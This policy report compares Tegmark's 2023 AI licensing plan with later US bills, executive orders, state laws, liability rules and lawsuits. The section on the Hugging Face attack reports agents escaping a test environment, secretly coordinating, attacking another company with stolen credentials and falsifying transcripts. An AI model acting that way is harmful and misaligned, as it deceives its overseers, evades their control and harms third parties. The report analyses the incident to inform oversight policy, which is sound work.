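FLI thought critics overstated how much open models distribute power, and it suggested publicly funded models and computing facilities as an alternative. The public models would have to be nearly as good as the companies' own to make up for what outside researchers would lose, which would be expensive. A US license requirement also would not bind a developer who publishes weights abroad. It could delay the spread of a dangerous model from an American company, but it probably could not hold back that capability for long.

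### What did Washington do instead?

As of December 2026, no federal license for general-purpose AI exists. The Next Web observed in September that the United States still had no statute equivalent to the EU's AI Act. Several bills and White House measures contain parts of Tegmark's plan:

| Measure | Closest part of the license | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Roadmap, May 2024 | Evaluation before deployment, in circumstances that committees would define | No, it advises committees |
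| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Compulsory testing before deployment | No, it is not law |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Government access before wider release | No, they can volunteer |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence | No, it is not law |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Outside audits and internal monitoring | No, it is voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked October 2026 | Outside evaluation and a power to block models | No, it is a company's proposal |

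In its Roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group leaned toward regulating AI by its use, with case-by-case requirements for high-risk applications. But it also asked committees to consider a regime based on what systems can do. It encouraged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards, rather than forbidding their release. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) praised the four senators and asked for faster action, but didn't mention licenses.

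A month later, FLI accepted that most AI, such as a system that only does financial forecasting, could be regulated according to its use. But it argued that if schools, hospitals, banks and armies all use the same model, it is hard to tell which authority's rules apply.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deployment, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill set no passing score, so a company could deploy a model that had done badly. This made it much weaker than the license they had proposed in 2023.

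FLI, by contrast, moved toward a ban. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, the two conditions that Tegmark defended in his debate with Dean Ball. The ban had been one sentence in the 2023 licensing plan, and now it was the whole demand. The requirements for lifting it had become more realistic, because they no longer included absolute certainty, which scientists can't reach. They had also become more political, because the public would have to agree.

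Tegmark still wanted approval for everything below that line. He joined a panel at the Capitol in April 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited him to brief senators privately, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Afterward, Tegmark told Fox News Digital that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026).

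A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a ban on superintelligence and a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill goes further than Tegmark's 2023 statement and is closer to the pause letter. It also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, which is one way to define the boundary that Tegmark left vague. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill sets this boundary in the wrong place.

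President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified testing process. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Nothing in that section of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

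The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently stop a model in some circumstances, but companies lack the predictable standards that a good licensing system would give them. Even the voluntary framework was not public by September, when advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it.

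Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, the administration's AI task force told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This reporting resembles the monitoring in Tegmark's plan.

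The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, whereas FLI wanted auditors employed or accredited by the government, with authority to prohibit a release.

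Congress may still pass something stronger. Gold reported in September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a safety bill, and that Representative Ro Khanna wanted certification for new models. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas Tegmark wanted it on the developer.

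## What did he ask for on security, oversight, liability and research, and what exists now?

Congress could adopt the rest of Tegmark's list without requiring any licenses. President Biden put part of it into effect six days after the forum, but that part lasted less than fifteen months.

### Registering chips and training runs

Tegmark wanted strict cybersecurity standards so that rivals could not steal American technology or turn the country's most powerful systems against it. He said that registering large chip purchases and training runs would help the government enforce these standards, but he did not say how large they would have to be.

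From a register like this, the government would learn who has enough chips to train a leading model and when they start training, but little about the model itself. Officials could then check a data center's security before it held anything worth stealing.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes registering the models instead. A developer would confidentially disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to pass any test. Businesses would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could take a dangerous one off the market by suspending its registration. Registration would therefore be close to a license that every applicant gets and the government can revoke.

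Biden's order of October 30, 2023 covered both hardware and models. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, to make companies report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. They had to describe their plans, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report their size and location. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and at full speed such a cluster would reach the training threshold in under 12 days:

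10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

This was most of the registration Tegmark wanted, but the order set no minimum security standard. A company had to describe its security measures but could comply even if they were weak. Hadfield adds that the order did not specify which safety tests to run. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the United States has had no registration system for AI models since.

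States have filled some of the gap. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety plan, including how they protect unreleased model weights, and the state can fine them for breaking it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. These laws are stronger than Biden's order in one way, because they legally require companies to follow their safety plans, although each company still writes its own.

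The main weakness of any such register is the threshold. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later debated Tegmark over banning superintelligence, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) that thresholds become outdated. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year, a fivefold gain. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 4 × 10^24 two years later, and its developer would not have to register it. Many thresholds also failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also starts to apply to small firms that are far from the frontier.

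Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole, including the models they use only internally. This is a better basis for security rules because a thief who gets into a company's network can take any model on it. Registering chips would still help the government find a large developer it doesn't know about.

### Would these rules have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

The government already knew about OpenAI when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the agents ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

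Registration would not have prevented this. Security standards might have, but only if they covered more than theft by outsiders, which was what Tegmark had in mind. These agents broke out, and they communicated through a shared software repository that did not keep its users' activity separate.

Monitoring was as big a problem as isolation. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that for several weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A useful standard would therefore have to require that someone watch the alerts and have the authority to stop the test.

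It is also doubtful whether California's reporting law, SB 53, covers an incident like this one. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count too, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this didn't meet that threshold. A law meant to give early warning should cover serious near misses.

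OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21 and let outsiders investigate. OpenAI and METR each published their findings on August 26, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what independent investigators need, none of which a register of chips would provide: the models themselves, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behavior.

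METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have that worry.

### One authority, or a referee?

The central authority Tegmark proposed could have held that right. He also wanted it to help coordinate the response to any emergency an AI system caused.

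In 2024, the Future of Life Institute described the division of work between this authority and existing agencies as a "hub and spoke" model. Suppose that a hospital and a bank use the same general-purpose AI model. The authority, as the hub, would test it once for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, so that other regulators wouldn't have to assess these alone. Health regulators would then decide whether the hospital could use it for diagnosis, and financial regulators would decide whether the bank could use it for loans.

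The institute cited the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as a precedent, since it grew out of a directorate in the Department of Homeland Security. A new AI body could likewise start inside the Energy or Commerce Department and become more independent later. This would save time. But CISA mostly advises companies and other agencies and has little power to regulate them, so while it is a good precedent for sharing expertise, it is a poor one for an authority that can keep a product off the market.

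Senator Rounds wanted a body that would provide only expertise. He told FedScoop that this "good referee", modeled on the standards body ASTM, would give technical help to federal agencies that need to understand AI better.

Ball makes the best case against a central regulator. He is less worried than Andreessen about AI companies capturing it, because in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about other groups with something to lose from AI, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, which could all direct their pressure at a single regulator. They might get it to require, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected politicians should settle such conflicts openly.

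This is a serious problem for Tegmark, because his licensing test would weigh a system's benefits against its "harmful side effects", and lawyers could call losing their jobs a harmful side effect. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the authority to a few questions, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that would make it narrower than the one he proposed.

Ball also doubts that the government would run a regulator well. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he thinks nobody can supervise advanced AI without using it. Congress may underfund an agency it claims to support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the popular export controls on AI chips with old computer systems and too little money.

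His alternative is competing private bodies that the government would authorize and oversee. Developers that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. But a reckless company could decline to join. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a related plan in which the government would decide how much risk is acceptable and license private regulators to keep risk within that limit. This leaves the most political decision with elected governments, although officials would still need enough expertise to notice when a private regulator was too lenient.

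The current arrangement is much closer to Rounds's referee than to the authority Tegmark asked for. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute soon after the forum and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center can develop voluntary standards, test models by agreement with their developers, and look for security flaws in foreign systems. Its 2025 mandate gave it no power to demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release. The voluntary reviews under Trump's June 2026 order did not change this.

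### Who pays when an AI system does harm?

Tegmark thought that liability would align companies' profit motives with public safety. A company that has to pay for the damage its systems do has a reason to prevent that damage, even if no regulator anticipated it.

Suppose a small company sells a health app built on a large developer's model. A user asks whether she can take two medicines together. The app says yes, and she ends up with liver damage and $400,000 in losses.

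Today she would mostly depend on state law. She could sue for negligence, but she would have to prove that a company had failed to take reasonable care, and the evidence would be in the company's files. She could also claim that the app was a defective product. In *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), a statement to the November forum on privacy and liability, the legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold warned that courts had for over a decade avoided deciding whether AI systems count as products. Arnold also pointed out that a powerful developer can use its contracts to pass the cost of liability on to smaller firms.

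Suppose a court finds the developer 60 percent responsible and the app company 40 percent, but the app company is bankrupt. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the user gets $240,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $400,000 from the developer, which would then have to try to recover $160,000 from the app company.

The Future of Life Institute proposed joint and several liability in 2024, along with rules that depend on the training compute of the general-purpose model:

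| Training compute | Rule | Can the developer escape by showing it was careful? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Strict liability | No |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | Presumed negligence | Yes, but it has to prove it |
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Existing law | Usually, and in a negligence case the user has to prove carelessness |

She would still have to show that the advice caused her injury. But if the model was in the middle group, the developer would have to produce its test records to defend itself, which is fair because only the developer has them.

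Strict liability for the top group is harder to justify in her case. FLI based it on the law of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as running a nuclear plant. Traditionally, that law imposes strict liability only for the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous. FLI included advanced AI because of the risk of catastrophe, and a mistake about two medicines is a different kind of harm. Unless Congress wrote the law more broadly, she might have to prove negligence.

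Liability also works worst for the disasters that Tegmark feared most. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of lawsuits gives it reason to worry about only a tenth of the harm. Lawsuits would also be impossible if a system killed everyone. Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem but not the second. Arnold suggested imposing more duties in advance where a harm would be hard to control or undo, and this seems right. Lawsuits can deal with harms such as bad medical advice, but they can't replace safety rules for the most dangerous systems.

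### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot?

Section 230 protects an online service when the content comes from "another information content provider". An AI company could argue that its chatbot only responds to what users type. The victim of a false statement could answer that the user asked a question and the company's system generated the statement.

The victim has the better argument in most cases, because the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The question is harder when a chatbot mostly repeats a web page, as a search engine does. The Future of Life Institute wanted to change the definition so that the operator of a generative AI system would always count as the provider of its output. That rule would be clear, but it could make a company liable for accurately quoting someone else's lie.

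Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove this protection in June 2023, four months before Tegmark asked for its removal. Hawley tried to pass the bill without a vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, as long as the developers publish enough information about those systems.

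Two rulings from May 2025 show what courts can do without new laws. A federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The defendants settled in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. In Georgia, a judge rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. She found, among other things, that the journalist who saw the output had not believed it and that Walters had suffered no damage. Neither ruling depended on Section 230, so fixing that law would not have decided either case, though it would remove a possible defense.

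### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general have acted without waiting for Congress. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. After the July attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

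The suit California Attorney General Bonta filed on November 16 is the most relevant to Tegmark's plan because it concerns what OpenAI did before releasing a product. Bonta argues that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition and created a public nuisance by knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and misleading the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

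Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

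OpenAI told Boone that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. It also replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That is a weak defense, since other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's tests safer, but it is a good argument for a general rule. If California wins, a judge will in effect write safety standards for one company, after the damage is done, while its competitors remain free to run similar tests.

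### Billions for AI, and how much for safety?

Halfway through Tegmark's forum, Schumer told reporters that the guests had agreed on federal funding of "at least $32 billion", FedScoop reported. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 had proposed doubling civilian AI research spending each year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, warned after the forum that the government could not usefully spend that much at once.

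Tegmark asked for money specifically for safety. He named no sum, so the senators could easily agree with him without committing to anything. In its 2024 Roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group endorsed $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. Its priorities included making AI more transparent, explainable and secure, and funding the AI Safety Institute. But they also included robotics, new materials, chip design, smart cities and election security, and the group reserved no share of the money for safety.

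The Future of Life Institute replied that innovation funding should include extensive safety research. It noted that AI startups had raised almost $50 billion in 2023, and that companies spent far less on safety than on making their systems more capable. This is a good reason to spend public money on safety first, since investors already pay for work on capabilities.

Congress had not passed the emergency AI funding the four senators wanted when Schumer lost his majority in January 2025. The clearest figure for safety funding is the AI Safety Institute's, which was up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. That is about 0.03% of the $32 billion target. The $10 million leaves out work elsewhere, including a partly privately funded $20 million program on safe learning systems that the National Science Foundation announced in 2023. Several agencies fund safety research under other names, so an exact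 total would be hard to calculate, but nothing suggests that it came close to the senators' target for AI as a whole.

METR estimated that its investigation of a single incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. At that price, 25 such investigations would use up the institute's whole $10 million budget, leaving nothing for salaries.

More research funding would not be enough by itself. Hadfield points out that academic researchers cannot afford to build the largest models, and that much of what is known about them is secret. If Congress paid a university to study how agents escape from a test, the researchers would still have to ask the companies for the best evidence.
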